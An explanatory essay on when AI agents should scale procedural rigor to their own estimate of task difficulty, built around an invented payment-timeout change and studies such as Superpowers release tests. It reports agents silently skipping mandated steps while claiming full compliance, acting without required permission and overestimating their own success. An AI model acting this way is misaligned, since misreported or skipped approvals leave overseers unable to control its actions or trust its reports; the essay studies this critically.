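# When an AI agent should scale procedural rigor to its own estimate of task difficulty

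## What is an agent deciding when it skips a step?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs, looking things up and sending messages. The person or organisation that gives the agent its task is its principal. Principals often prescribe part of the method as well as the goal. They may want a plan before any editing, a test run afterwards, or a manager's approval before the agent transfers money. A mandated step is an action the principal requires during a task, whether or not the result would be right without it. Procedural rigor is how many of the possible steps an agent carries out, and how thoroughly.

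Many tasks look too small for the full procedure. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) give the example of an agent asked to replace the icon on one of a home page's two e-mail links with the icon from the other. They write that a capable agent may spend several minutes re-reading the icon library and the site's directory before changing two lines. In their simulation of this task, a policy of reading everything first opened all seven project files and took about eleven times the minimum effort needed. They designed that policy to be over-cautious, so the figure does not measure any real agent, but they found a milder version of the same behavior in a live agent running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

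The obvious remedy is to give the agent discretion to decide, case by case, whether to carry out a step and how fully, so that it can do less when the task is easy. Whether this is wise depends on what "easy" means and what the step was for.

### A change of one number

In an invented example, an online shop's payment service sends each charge to a bank and waits up to 30 seconds for an answer. If the bank has not answered within this limit, called the request timeout, the service cancels the charge and reports a failure. Some banks are slow and customers are complaining, so the shop's engineers ask an agent to raise the timeout to 60 seconds. They require four steps: reading the code that uses the value (including code in other services that depend on it), running the tests, getting approval from the payment service's owner, and recording the change in a log.

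The edit changes one number in one file, raising the timeout from 30 seconds to 60. But the checkout service, which sends charges to the payment service, resends any charge that gets no answer within 45 seconds. With the 30-second timeout, it almost never had to, because the payment service reported a success or failure before then. With the 60-second timeout, a charge that takes the bank 50 seconds is still running when checkout resends it, so both charges go through and the customer pays twice.

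This is a hidden-hard task, one that looks trivial but has a complication the agent has not seen. The events in the story are common. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide for engineers, warns that a call that times out may still have taken effect, and that calls with side effects are unsafe to repeat unless they are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. In *createPayment node.js sdk api call times out but still creates payment*, a post on the forum of the payment company Square, a developer describes calls that ran past a three-second limit. The software told customers that something had gone wrong, but their cards were charged anyway, and customers who tried again paid twice.

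Timeouts in one system also constrain timeouts in another. According to the Amazon Web Services help page *How can I prevent an Amazon SQS message from invoking my Lambda*, a queue that feeds a function must hide each message from other workers for at least six times the function's timeout plus its batching delay. With no batching delay, raising the function's timeout from 30 to 60 seconds raises the minimum for the queue, which is a separate service, from 180 to 360 seconds. If an engineer forgets to update the queue, the function may process the same message twice.

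### Four meanings of "simple"

Someone who calls the timeout change simple might mean that it takes few actions, that it is very likely to work, that a failure would do little harm, or that the agent has made many similar changes.

Psychologists also define task complexity inconsistently. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, cite a survey that found 24 definitions of the term, and they complain that researchers treat complexity and difficulty as interchangeable. Learning the symbols of the chemical elements is difficult, because there are many, but it is not complex, because a student can learn each one alone. Beckmann, Birney and Goode, in *Beyond psychometrics*, instead define complexity as the demand that the task and the situation impose, and difficulty as how well a particular person copes with that demand.

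The second version suits agents well. Difficulty is then how likely this agent is to fail at this task, and a difficulty estimate is the agent's own judgement of that likelihood, made before or during the work. Stakes are separate from difficulty and cover how much harm a failure would do and how hard it would be to undo.

An agent can see only the number of actions in the request. In its guide to the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic advises users, "If you could describe the diff in one sentence, skip the plan." The diff is the list of changed lines, so "Raise the timeout from 30 to 60 seconds" passes that test. Anthropic also recommends planning when the user is uncertain about the approach or does not know the code, so its advice depends on confidence and familiarity as well as size. In the shop example, these criteria conflict.

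Familiarity is probably the most misleading of the four. An agent may have seen thousands of timeout changes in training, but none with this shop's 45-second rule. Chen and colleagues explain that the same material is simple for an expert and complex for a novice because the expert retrieves the relevant knowledge from memory instead of working it out. The agent is an expert on timeouts but a novice at this shop, and it can't tell from the request which kind of knowledge it will need.

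Variations on the task separate the four meanings further:

| Task | Few actions? | Likely to come out right? | Low stakes? | Familiar? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the payment timeout to 60 seconds | Yes | No | No | The type of change, not the system |
| Make the same change in a test copy that moves no money | Yes | No | Yes | The type of change, not the system |
| Correct one misspelled word in 200 help pages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
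| Permanently delete last year's payment records | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The deletion is the example to remember when an agent reports high confidence. It takes one command, which will almost certainly work, but nobody can undo it if the agent has picked the wrong year.

Government auditors already treat likelihood and harm as separate questions. The US Government Accountability Office, which sets the rules for federal agencies' internal checks, says in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) that managers designing a check should consider its purpose, the likelihood that something goes wrong and the size of the impact if it does. Some professions go further and sort jobs into tiers by consequence, each with a fixed set of steps, regardless of what the worker thinks of the job.

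### What the steps are for

The engineers' four steps have different purposes. Reading the code helps produce the result, since the agent cannot choose a safe value without knowing what depends on that value. The tests check the result. The owner's approval authorises the change, and the log entry records it.

Others who have listed such steps divided them similarly. GAO lists verifications and reconciliations as one kind of transaction control, and authorisations and approvals as another. It also wants agencies to separate authority over an operation from accounting for it. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated organisation, separately checks whether an agent does the assigned work correctly, compares figures with the authoritative source, keeps truthful records, and waits for approval before an irreversible action.

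How easy a task is directly affects how useful the steps for producing and checking the work are. If the agent really is almost certain to get the change right, further reading will teach it little and the tests will probably find nothing. Skipping those steps may still be a mistake when the stakes are high, but the agent is at least estimating something relevant to the decision.

Approval is different because the decision belongs to the owner, however sure the agent is of the answer. Suppose that checkout had no retry rule and 60 seconds were technically harmless. The owner might still refuse, perhaps because they would rather show customers a failure after 30 seconds than keep them waiting for 60, or because they plan to change banks next week. The agent would have made no mistake in either case. GAO's definition of a valid transaction includes the same idea, since it requires both that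 the transaction really happened and that staff carried it out by the prescribed procedure.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those 921 they broke at least one procedural rule, and in 164 of the 254 they lacked a necessary permission. Grading only the outcomes would have counted all 254 as successes. Breaches were more common in hard cases than in light ones (45% of the outcome-complete runs against 11%), so a task looking easy is not the only reason agents leave out permissions.

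A log entry is for people who weren't there when the change was made. If customers start being charged twice, an engineer will look for recent changes near the payment system, and one line in the log could save days. The engineer needs that line even if the change felt easy to the agent, and easy changes are more likely to be forgotten. A correct result doesn't replace the record either. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four models written business procedures to follow. When the task was checking business customers, the models skipped the procedure's verification steps in 31% to 49% of their correct answers, depending on the model. This is called ungrounded success, and it can't be detected from the final answer alone.

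A task's ease has some bearing on approvals and logs. A small change needs only a short log entry. Approval requests can also wear people out, and according to Anthropic's guide, by about the tenth one a user is clicking through without reviewing. That is a good reason for an owner to announce that certain small changes no longer need approval. The owner has the right to decide this, so an agent that relies on the announcement isn't overriding anyone, but an agent that decides on its own to skip approval is overriding the owner.

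One step can also have several purposes. If the owner of the payment service remembered the 45-second rule, which is possible, the approval would also have worked as a check. An agent that skips the approval as a formality loses both the approval and the chance that the owner catches the mistake.

### Ways of doing less

"Skipping" covers several kinds of behaviour, and some of them are harmless.

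The agent may think less while still completing every mandated step. It does not deliberate over the choice between 58 and 60 seconds, but it still reads the code, runs the tests, asks the owner and writes the log entry. Much research on saving computation concerns how hard a model should think. Yin and Feng distinguish this from their own question of which files, tools and steps a task needs.

An agent can also do a step more briefly. It might read the code in the payment service but not in checkout, or run the tests for one module instead of the whole suite. How much the agent can shorten a step depends on the principal's wording. "Run the tests" allows some shortening, while "Read the code that uses the value, including code in other services" allows hardly any.

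In an open skip, the agent leaves the step out and reports that it did, ideally before the change goes live. For example, it might tell the engineers that it hasn't read checkout's code because the change looked confined to one file. The engineers can then object or read the code themselves. If the procedure demands strict compliance, meaning the agent must carry out every mandated step whether or not it thinks the step is useful in that case, an open skip is still a breach, but one that people can correct.

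An agent that skips a step silently takes that chance away. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) describes an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each file individually, without scripts. The assistant promises to, then summarises all fifty files in one batched call. Shin measures the gap as the rate at which a model agrees to a procedure minus the rate at which it follows the procedure. Shin calculates the rate of following from the log of tool calls, which is a trace, the recorded sequence of what an agent did, as distinct from its own account.

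A brief step becomes a silent skip when the agent reports it as a full one. If the agent opens one file out of eight and writes "reviewed all code that uses the timeout", it has silently skipped seven files. This shows up less reliably in traces than a missing step does. Schabert and Peters, for instance, counted a run as following the procedure if the model called at least half of the expected tools, whether or not it used the results.

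### The circularity problem

An agent that wants to skip the reading because the change is trivial would need to do the reading to justify that judgment. Until then it has only the wording of the request and a glance at one file, and both suggest a change of one number. The 45-second rule is in code that the agent will open only if it does the reading. More generally, the step an agent is tempted to skip is often the one that would have revealed the difficulty.

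In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), an agent that predicts success before work begins gets the task description and may read the code, but it cannot run anything. It has to rely on cues such as how complicated the code looks.

Yin and Feng tested an agent that guesses a task's difficulty, scope and risk, and its own confidence, from the wording and at most one quick search. It then takes the shortest path that fits the guess, and widens its search if a final check fails. They designed 18 of the benchmark's 121 simulated edits so that the wording suggested a local change but hid a dependency that a text search could not find. The agent underestimated all 18, but it still completed every task because the final check failed on those 18 and triggered a wider search. When Yin and Feng removed the wider search, the agent failed exactly those 18 tasks, and its success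 rate fell from 100% to 85.1%. When they instead reworded the instructions so that the agent underestimated a third of all tasks, success stayed at 100% and the average cost rose by less than 9%.

So a poor estimate did little damage as long as a reliable check came after it. But the simulator's check detected every missed dependency, and real projects often have no such check. In the shop, the payment service's tests do not involve checkout, and they use a stand-in for the bank that answers at once. The tests pass with a timeout of 60 seconds, so the agent has no reason to look further.

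Telling the agent to check more may not help either if the agent designs the checks. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, found that agents checked their work often but remained too optimistic. They estimated their own score in 89% of runs, and these estimates averaged 25 points above their performance on hidden cases. The checks resembled the cases the agents already had. An agent that believes the timeout matters in one file will write its tests for that file.

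People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have missed a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants reviewed a coding agent's work that contained silent defects, and they were about as confident when a defect remained as when they had dealt with it. Their sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a somewhat better guide. Participants who caught one defect and missed another rated their thoroughness nearly one point higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught the defect.

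An agent can sometimes judge whether a step is needed without doing it first. If it read checkout's code yesterday, it has good reason not to read it again today. A quick search for the name of the timeout setting takes almost no time, although here it would miss a retry rule with a different name. Someone may also know how often such changes cause incidents, though the engineers are more likely to know this than the agent. If, say, six of the shop's last 200 one-line configuration changes caused an incident, 3% is a fair starting estimate for the next one, and no one has to open a file to get it.

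## What are agents told to do when a task looks trivial?

The engineers in the timeout example wrote their own four steps. Many people who use a coding agent write far less, so the agent relies on instructions from the model's maker or a third party. These instructions differ on small tasks. Some let the model judge whether a task is small, some let the user decide, and others have required the same procedure for every task.

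### Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide* (2025) reproduces the instructions that the model behind Codex, the company's coding agent, received with every task. One line told it to skip the planning tool for "straightforward tasks (roughly the easiest 25%)". The tool keeps a list of sub-tasks, which the agent shares with the user and updates as it works. OpenAI recommended the same prompt for the GPT-5.1 versions of the model.

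Here the model has to judge which tasks are in the easiest quarter, and the figure is little help because the model sees one task at a time and can't rank it against the others. The easiest quarter also depends on the team's work. A team that mostly fixes typos could skip planning far more often than one that mostly edits payment code. The model probably took the line to mean only that a fair number of tasks need no plan. The line also didn't mention stakes, only difficulty.

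The prompt's rules on approval, by contrast, applied however easy the agent found the task. Depending on the user's settings, the agent had to ask before running a command that its restricted workspace blocked, or before taking a destructive action that the user hadn't requested.

OpenAI's newer advice to developers, *Using GPT-6.2*, includes sample prompts that ask the model to lean towards action and to stop for the user only in a few situations, such as a significant change in scope, a decision the user has to make, or an irreversible or destructive step. Otherwise the model should make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them. Another sample prompt tells the model to skip new tests unless the user asks for them, the project requires them, or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests would miss. The guide contains no percentage. Its rule about tests is better than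 "the easiest 25%" because it depends on what the tests might find, though it can't help an agent that hasn't read checkout's code.

OpenAI largely lets people who use Codex directly decide whether to ask for a plan. Its *Best practices* advises them to ask for one when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe, and lists skipping the plan on complex, multi-step work as a common mistake.

*Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that leaner prompts raised scores in OpenAI's internal coding tests by 10–15% and cut the amount of text the model processed by 41–66%. But a shorter prompt isn't the same as a shorter procedure, and a coding score may not reflect a missing approval or log entry. OpenAI makes a similar concession in *GPT-5.3-Codex*. It tuned that model's prompt partly for "bias for action" and recommends more autonomy when developers run tests, but says more clarification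 may be desirable in real use.

Anthropic addresses its one-sentence test for Claude Code to the user, who decides whether to turn on plan mode. In that mode, the agent reads and answers questions but changes nothing. For a typo, a new log line or a renamed variable, Anthropic suggests asking for the edit directly. Leaving the decision to the user has an advantage over asking the model, because the user may know things that the request leaves out, such as which other services have broken before.

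Anthropic describes the instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file the agent reads at the start of every session, as advisory, so an engineer who writes "always get the owner's approval" there has only given advice. For anything that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. It also warns that the agent loses important rules in a long file, so adding more can make the agent less likely to follow them.

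### Superpowers: a design for everything

Superpowers is an open-source set of process instructions for coding agents, built by Jesse Vincent and colleagues at the company Prime Radiant. Anthropic's plugin directory page, *Superpowers*, lists 1,009,371 installs. The instructions come as skills, which are text files that an agent loads when they are relevant. The project's front page, Prime Radiant's *Superpowers*, describes them as "Mandatory workflows, not suggestions." The brainstorming skill applies after a request and before the agent writes any code, and Vincent changed how it handles small tasks several times in 2026.

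The first of these changes came after Vincent asked for a to-do list app and the agent started building at once, even though the skill already described a design process. *Superpowers v4.3.0* (Claude, 2026), a release post that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote at Vincent's request, describes how they gave Claude Code the same prompt with different versions of the skill and recorded every tool call. With the original skill, the agent opened the brainstorming instructions and then skipped the whole process they described. When Vincent asked why, the model answered that presenting a design in sections of 200 to 300 words had seemed absurd for a to-do list, so it had dismissed the process as overkill.

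A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. But if this account is right, the agent skipped the design, which could have been two lines long, because one instruction was too demanding for the task.

Version 4.3.0 of the skill removed the choice. A later copy, Agentpedia's *Brainstorming Skill* (2026), forbids the agent to write any code until the user has approved a design, and applies this to every project "regardless of perceived simplicity", including configuration changes. The design can be a few sentences long, but the checklist also requires two or three alternative approaches, a saved design document, the user's review of that document and then a separate implementation plan.

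When Vincent and the model repeated the test, the agent proposed three approaches, presented a design and stopped for approval. Claude doesn't give the number of runs. The release also fixed a startup script that had been failing to load Superpowers' general instructions. Since the wording and the loading changed together, the test can't show that the stricter wording made the difference.

An agent that skips a step may have lost the instruction rather than judged it unnecessary, so missing instructions are worth ruling out. In October, Vincent reported another case in his release notes, which Releasebot's *Jesse Vincent Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. When Claude Code compresses a long conversation, it keeps only the first 20,000 characters of each skill. In one session this cut off a rule limiting repairs to five rounds, and the agent ran 18 rounds on a single task.

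### Dropping a review that found nothing extra

Vincent wanted a design every time, but he was willing to remove steps that weren't worth the time they took. Until version 5.0.6, in March 2026, a fresh agent reviewed each design and plan, proposed fixes and read the document again, up to three times. According to the release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github obra/superpowers v5.0.6*, this added about 25 minutes and doubled the length of a run. Vincent replaced the loop with a checklist that the original agent works through in about 30 seconds, looking for gaps, contradictions and ambiguous wording.

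*Superpowers v5.0.6* (Claude, 2026) reports that the old loop found three to five faults per run, about as many as a quick read-through. Quality scores were identical with and without the loop across five versions, with five trials each.

The test is decent evidence against a 25-minute step that was supposed to help every time, but poor evidence about rare failures. If the loop would have prevented a serious mistake in one plan out of 50, a set of 25 plans would contain no such case about 60% of the time, so the test would usually miss the benefit. The risk of such a mistake is acceptable when planning a to-do list but not when planning a payment system.

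Still, Vincent removed the step for all users after measuring it, so no agent had to guess in the middle of a job whether a plan needed review. He also left the user's approval in place and kept separate reviewers for finished code.

In *Superpowers 6*, a post on his blog Massively Parallel Procrastination, Vincent says that users still complain most often about how much text the agents process, since they pay for it. Version 6 merged two code reviewers into one and gave the merged reviewer a prepared package of changes, among other savings. In one experiment from that work, trimming went wrong. Five reviewers received only the list of changed lines, without the description of what the change was for. None of them noticed that the description was missing, and they confidently judged the work against other rules instead. Vincent calls the test suite "still relatively young".

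### Three sizes, then the agent's choice

Version 6.3.0, released in August, began scaling the procedure to the task. The skill, *brainstorming*, published under Vincent's account name, obra, has the agent put each request in one of three tiers. A "spike" is a question about feasibility, and any code it produces is throwaway. A "bounded" task is a well-defined change to existing code. An "architectural" task creates something new or changes connections that other parts of the system rely on.

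Only the architectural tier required a written specification. For a bounded task, the agent could describe its design in the chat, and for a spike, two or three sentences were enough. The agent needed the user's approval every time.

Vincent also tried to limit the damage from a wrong classification. The agent had to announce its choice so that the user could overrule it. A task counted as bounded only if the agent could read the existing code it would change; familiarity with that kind of program wasn't enough. When in doubt, the agent had to choose the heavier tier, and if it discovered a complication later, it could move up but never down. These rules are sensible for an agent that tends to underestimate difficulty, but they can't help if it never discovers the complication.

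Waiting for people can also hold up work. The same release let a coordinating agent settle most conflicts within an approved plan by itself, because one session had been blocked for almost nine hours over a question the agent could have decided. According to the notes on Releasebot, destructive and irreversible actions still had to wait for a human.

On October 10, version 7.0.0 went further. After working out what the user wanted, the agent chose a size for the task and told the user, who could override it. In the copy of the skill on Smithery, a directory of agent skills, the instruction for "A quick, clear task" is "do it". Another copy, skills.sh's *brainstorming*, gives the example of a request to make an icon cornflower blue. Version 7.0.0 removed the approval step for tasks of this size. It also removed the step for users who chose to skip the agent's opening questions, though someone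 who wants fewer questions may still want to see the design.

Eleven days later Vincent released version 7.0.1. Users had complained that the questions were annoying and formulaic, and some had seen the agent skip the design document and start building. According to the notes on Releasebot, the agent in one test scenario skipped the document without asking in all 24 runs before the change and in 3 of 24 after it.

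The drop is far too large to be chance, but the test is small. The agent still skipped in 3 of 24 runs, so the true rate of skipping in that scenario could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%, and other scenarios could have quite different rates. Vincent counted missing documents and didn't report whether the resulting software was any worse. The agent also didn't necessarily get better at judging size, because version 7.0.1 gave it less discretion. That version required a design document even for a small change and forbade building before the user approved it.

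Version 7.0.2 followed on November 3. When a request leaves nothing open, the agent's first message is now a short design for the user to approve. In test conversations graded by judges who didn't know which version they were reading, the agent never built anything before approval, compared with four times under 7.0.1. Pointless questions fell from 41 to 23. Vincent also gave the agent more freedom over its method. It now decides where to put files and whether to look further into something, and tells the user instead of asking. Deciding not to look further could cause trouble in the timeout example.

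### Excuses and rebuttals

Some instruction sets include a table that lists thoughts that might lead the agent to skip a step, with an answer to each. Osmani (2026) calls these anti-rationalization tables in *Agent Skills*, a post about another set of engineering skills. To the excuse "This task is too simple to need a spec", his answer is that the task still needs criteria for success, though five lines are enough.

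Osmani reasons that language models are very good at producing plausible arguments for skipping work. If the agent starts to compose one, the rebuttal is already in the text it is working from. Version 6.3.0 of Superpowers used the same device for judging the size of a task. According to obra, an agent that wants to call a task bounded to avoid writing a specification should treat that wish as a sign of doubt and take the heavier path.

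The direct evidence is thin. In July, Vincent deleted a passage from a different skill that explained why tests should come before code. He then tested agents with a user who pressed them to write the code first and the tests afterwards. According to the notes on Releasebot, agents wrote tests first in 5 of 10 runs, down from 8 of 10 before the deletion. Vincent moved the arguments into the skill's table of excuses instead of dropping them. If the deletion had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time. Vincent says he saw the effect with both Claude and Codex, which slightly strengthens the evidence. But he was testing the removal of the arguments, so the figures don't show that a table works better than a paragraph.

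It is also reasonable to object that the tables give an agent no way to distinguish a bad excuse from a good reason worded the same way. Superpowers' general skill, in the copy published as Tessl's *using-superpowers*, lists "I need more context first" among the thoughts that should make an agent stop, because the agent is supposed to look for a relevant skill before doing anything else. But an agent that wants more context is often right. Mondoo, a security company whose scanner checks agent skills, flagged this table in a repackaged copy for telling the agent to disregard its own reasoning.

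The reply "Simple means a short design, not no design" avoids most of this problem because the agent can be right that the task is simple and still have to do a small amount of work. It would work less well for a step that can't be shortened, such as getting the owner's permission.

### The timeout change under these instructions

Suppose the shop's engineers had written no procedure and asked only for a timeout of 60 seconds, explaining that some banks are slow. The published instructions would probably lead to these results:

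| Instructions | Who judges the size? | Probable course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex prompt, 2025 | Model | Edits without a plan |
| GPT-6.2 sample prompts | Model | Edits, runs existing checks and states any assumptions |
| Claude Code guide | User | User skips the plan and asks for the edit |
| Superpowers 4.3.0 | Nobody; all projects get a design | Presents a design and waits |
| Superpowers 6.3.0 | Agent; user can overrule | Calls it bounded, describes it in chat and waits |
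| Superpowers 7.0.0 | Agent; user can overrule | Makes the change at once |
| Superpowers 7.0.2 | Agent | Presents a short design and waits |

OpenAI's rule about irreversible actions might not stop the agent, because editing a number in a file is easy to reverse. The harm comes later, when the shop deploys the change and customers pay twice. An agent that considers only its own next action will miss that harm.

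The versions of Superpowers that wait for approval do better, but mostly because they give someone a chance to remember the 45-second rule. A short design might read, "Change the timeout from 30 to 60 seconds in the payment settings and run the payment tests." It doesn't mention checkout, and the person approving it is the user who just asked for the change. Their approval can catch misunderstandings about what they want, but it doesn't replace permission from the payment service's owner, who may be someone else and may never see the conversation.

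Under version 6.3.0, the correct tier is arguably architectural because checkout depends on how long the payment service takes to respond. The agent would have to read checkout's code to know this. The skill's instructions include checking files, documents and recent changes before presenting a bounded design, so a careful agent could find the retry rule in time, but a less careful one would check only the payment service and miss it.

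Agents also tend to take instructions about testing narrowly. Vincent reported in September, in the notes on Releasebot, that when a task named one test file, agents ran only that file in 11 of 12 trials and missed a failing test in a neighbouring file. He changed the skill to require the project's whole suite. In the shop, even the whole suite might not test the two services together.

### When the agent disagrees with a written step

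With the shop's four steps back in place, the agent may think one of them is pointless for a one-number change. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published general principles for their models that are relevant here, although neither wrote them specifically about small tasks.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because people who write rules can't foresee every case. It keeps firm rules mainly for situations where mistakes would have severe consequences or where predictability matters most. Anthropic's guidance on instructions gives Claude much less freedom to drop a step that looks pointless. Claude should treat an operator, meaning a business that builds a product on the model, somewhat like a trusted employer. It should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one,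 and a rule requiring approval for changes to payment code clearly meets that standard.

The constitution also covers obstacles that agents meet during long independent work, such as a failed test or a confirmation that takes time. Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that an instruction or safeguard doesn't apply. Deciding that a change is too small to need approval is one such conclusion. Anthropic would rather Claude report that it can't complete the task as specified than work around the safeguard.

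The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. If the shop had put its approval rule in the developer's instructions, a user in a hurry couldn't waive it unless the developer allowed that. Under the Model Spec, the model should also respect both the exact wording of an instruction and the intent behind it.

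An agent could misuse the spirit of an instruction to excuse itself from a step, for example by deciding that the log is only for important changes. But the purpose of a step can also require more work than its wording does. Running the payment service's own tests, which pass, literally satisfies "Run the tests." The engineers wanted to know whether the new timeout breaks anything, so the agent needs to test checkout as well. Both the wording and the purpose of the approval step require the agent to wait for the owner's answer, and an agent that considers the step a waste of time can tell the owner so while it waits.

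## When is skipping a step worth the risk, and who should decide?

For a single task, the choice is between two costs. Carrying out a checking step costs c, which includes time, money and delay. Leaving it out costs p × d × L on average, where p is the chance that the work contains a fault, d is the share of such faults that the step would catch, and L is the loss if a fault gets through. An agent that wants the lowest average cost should skip the step only if

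p × d × L < c

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand used nearly the same comparison to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent. He weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause.

Difficulty affects p and stakes affect L, so an agent that reports it is almost certain to succeed has given only p. It is also easy to get d wrong. The payment service's tests can't detect the double charge in the timeout example, so their d for that fault is zero, but reading checkout's code would very probably reveal it. The value of a step's d also depends on the other steps. If the owner would have remembered the 45-second rule anyway, the agent's reading adds little. But the agent may skip the reading because it expects the owner to check, and the owner may approve because they assume the agent has read the code.

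The inequality covers only checking steps, not approvals or log entries.

### A thousand tasks

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 tasks, of which 900 are easy and 100 are harder than they look. It labels 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones trivial, so 740 tasks get that label and 20 of them are hard. Hard tasks go wrong 30% of the time, and easy ones never do. The checking step catches 80% of faults and takes 5 units of effort, such as minutes of an engineer's time.

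If the agent skips the step on all 740, it saves 3,700 units. The 20 hard tasks produce six faults on average, and the step would have caught 4.8 of them. Skipping is worthwhile only if a fault does less than 3,700 ÷ 4.8, or about 771, units of harm. If a unit is one minute of work, that is about 13 hours, and charging a few hundred customers twice could easily do more harm than that.

A second agent is just as good with easy tasks but calls 60% of the hard ones trivial:

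| | Calls 20% of hard tasks trivial | Calls 60% of hard tasks trivial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks called trivial | 740 | 780 |
| Hard tasks among them | 20 | 60 |
| Units saved by skipping | 3,700 | 3,900 |
| Extra faults let through | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| Break-even loss per fault | 771 | 271 |
| Result if a fault costs 400 | Gains 1,780 | Loses 1,860 |

Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference. The first agent classifies 80% of the tasks correctly and the second 76%, but the second's break-even loss is almost two thirds lower. An agent that called every task trivial would be right 90% of the time, and its break-even loss would be only 208. The useful measure is discrimination, which is how well an estimate separates the tasks that will fail from those that will succeed.

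The estimate also changes the best decision only within a range of stakes. For the first agent, that range is a fault cost between about 68 and 771 units. The agent should never skip the step above that range and should always skip it below, where the step isn't worth 5 units even on tasks the agent calls hard. For the second agent, the range is narrower, from 115 to 271. A principal who knows that payment faults cost thousands can require the step without asking either agent how hard a payment task looks.

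These figures assume that the principal knows the real failure rate. An agent working alone would have to use its own estimate. About 0.8% of the 740 tasks the first agent calls trivial contain a fault. If the agent believed the rate was 0.1%, it would calculate a break-even loss of 6,250 instead of 771, and would skip checks on work where a single fault could cause a loss in the thousands. Such optimistic errors are likely, given how far the agents in OWE-Bench overestimated their own scores.

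The example probably also understates the risk of skipping steps, because it treats all hard tasks alike. An agent that calls a hard task trivial hasn't noticed the complication, so it can't deal with it. If the 20 misjudged tasks went wrong 60% of the time rather than 30%, the break-even loss would be 385.

### Rare losses and shared mistakes

L is an average, and a few enormous losses can make up most of it. Suppose 499 of every 500 faults each cause a loss of 100 units and the other causes a loss of a million. The average is then about 2,100, far above the first agent's break-even point of 771. For every 1,000 tasks, skipping the step saves 3,700 units and causes an average total loss of about 10,000.

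The team's records would probably still look excellent. At 4.8 extra faults per 1,000 tasks, the million-unit fault occurs about once in 104,000 tasks. A team that reviewed its first 10,000 tasks would have about a 91% chance of finding none, and its accounts would show a comfortable profit from skipping. People who skip a step many times without harm can draw the same wrong conclusion. The principal has to estimate large losses from something other than its own recent history, such as what a fault could do to the system or other companies' accidents. If one loss would bankrupt the shop, even a favourable average isn't enough to justify skipping, because the shop wouldn't survive to collect the later savings.

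Copies of one model can also all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 shops each ask an agent to change a timeout, and each change has a 1% chance of causing a fault. The expected number of faults is one, whether or not the faults are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more shops have a fault is less than one in a million. But if all the agents are copies of one model with the same blind spot, there could be a 1% chance that all 100 shops fail together.

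If each fault does the same harm however many there are, the inequality gives the same result in both cases, but often the harm per fault depends on the number of faults. One shop with double charges can call its bank, but if 100 shops call the same bank on the same afternoon, they will wait much longer for help and each will lose more.

Checks are also weaker when reviewers make the same mistakes. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of faults, only 4% get past both. If the second reviewer is another copy of the model and misses exactly the same faults, 20% get past both, and the second review has a d of zero. A clean record from thousands of similar tasks is also weaker evidence than it appears, since the copies may have been right every time for one reason that doesn't hold in the next case.

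Copies are easier to correct than people because once someone finds the blind spot, a single new instruction can go to every agent. A company that introduces a change gradually may find the blind spot after one failure instead of 100. But someone has to look at the whole group, because an agent deciding about its own task can't see how many copies are making the same decision.

### Following a rule that misfires

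The usual argument for fixed rules about checking starts from the fact that an agent will sometimes have the wrong values for p, d or L, and that the principal knows this beforehand. An agent that always had the right values would not need such rules.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation with a justification behind it. For example, a minimum driving age of 16 is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive. It serves that aim poorly, since some 15-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. When the age limit conflicts with its aim, a person who treats the limit as a rule of thumb follows the aim, while a person who treats it as a rule still follows the limit.

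Schauer accepts that people who follow rules will sometimes do unjust or silly things, but he argues that people who may abandon a rule whenever it looks silly will also misjudge what is silly. Someone designing a procedure should compare all the mistakes under each arrangement, and can reasonably prefer one that produces six in a thousand to one that produces ten. Pointing to one of the six doesn't refute this, Schauer says, just as throwing a double six doesn't show that twelve is a more likely total than seven.

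The numbers six and ten are only illustrations, and they could be the other way round. Schauer doesn't think rules are always good, only that nobody should assume more freedom means fewer errors. He also weighs mistakes by their harm. If an agent follows a checking rule strictly, it will sometimes check unnecessarily, but most of those mistakes waste only a few minutes. A mistaken skip can do a lot of harm, so a good arrangement could produce many more unnecessary checks than mistaken skips.

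Schauer grants that even a rule that seems to fit perfectly may fail in circumstances nobody could have imagined. His comparison already counts these failures among the rule's mistakes, so they defeat the rule only if they are common or serious enough. Suppose the payment service breaks at three in the morning while its owner is asleep. Waiting for approval may lose the shop hundreds of sales, which makes c enormous, and an owner who never considered this has written a bad rule for that night.

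The retry rule in checkout was another unforeseen case, and there the written procedure would have helped. The engineers could require the agent to read code in other services without knowing about the 45 seconds, as long as they knew that other services sometimes contain surprises. A broad check partly guards against what its author doesn't know, so an agent that skips it because the author couldn't foresee everything has misunderstood its purpose.

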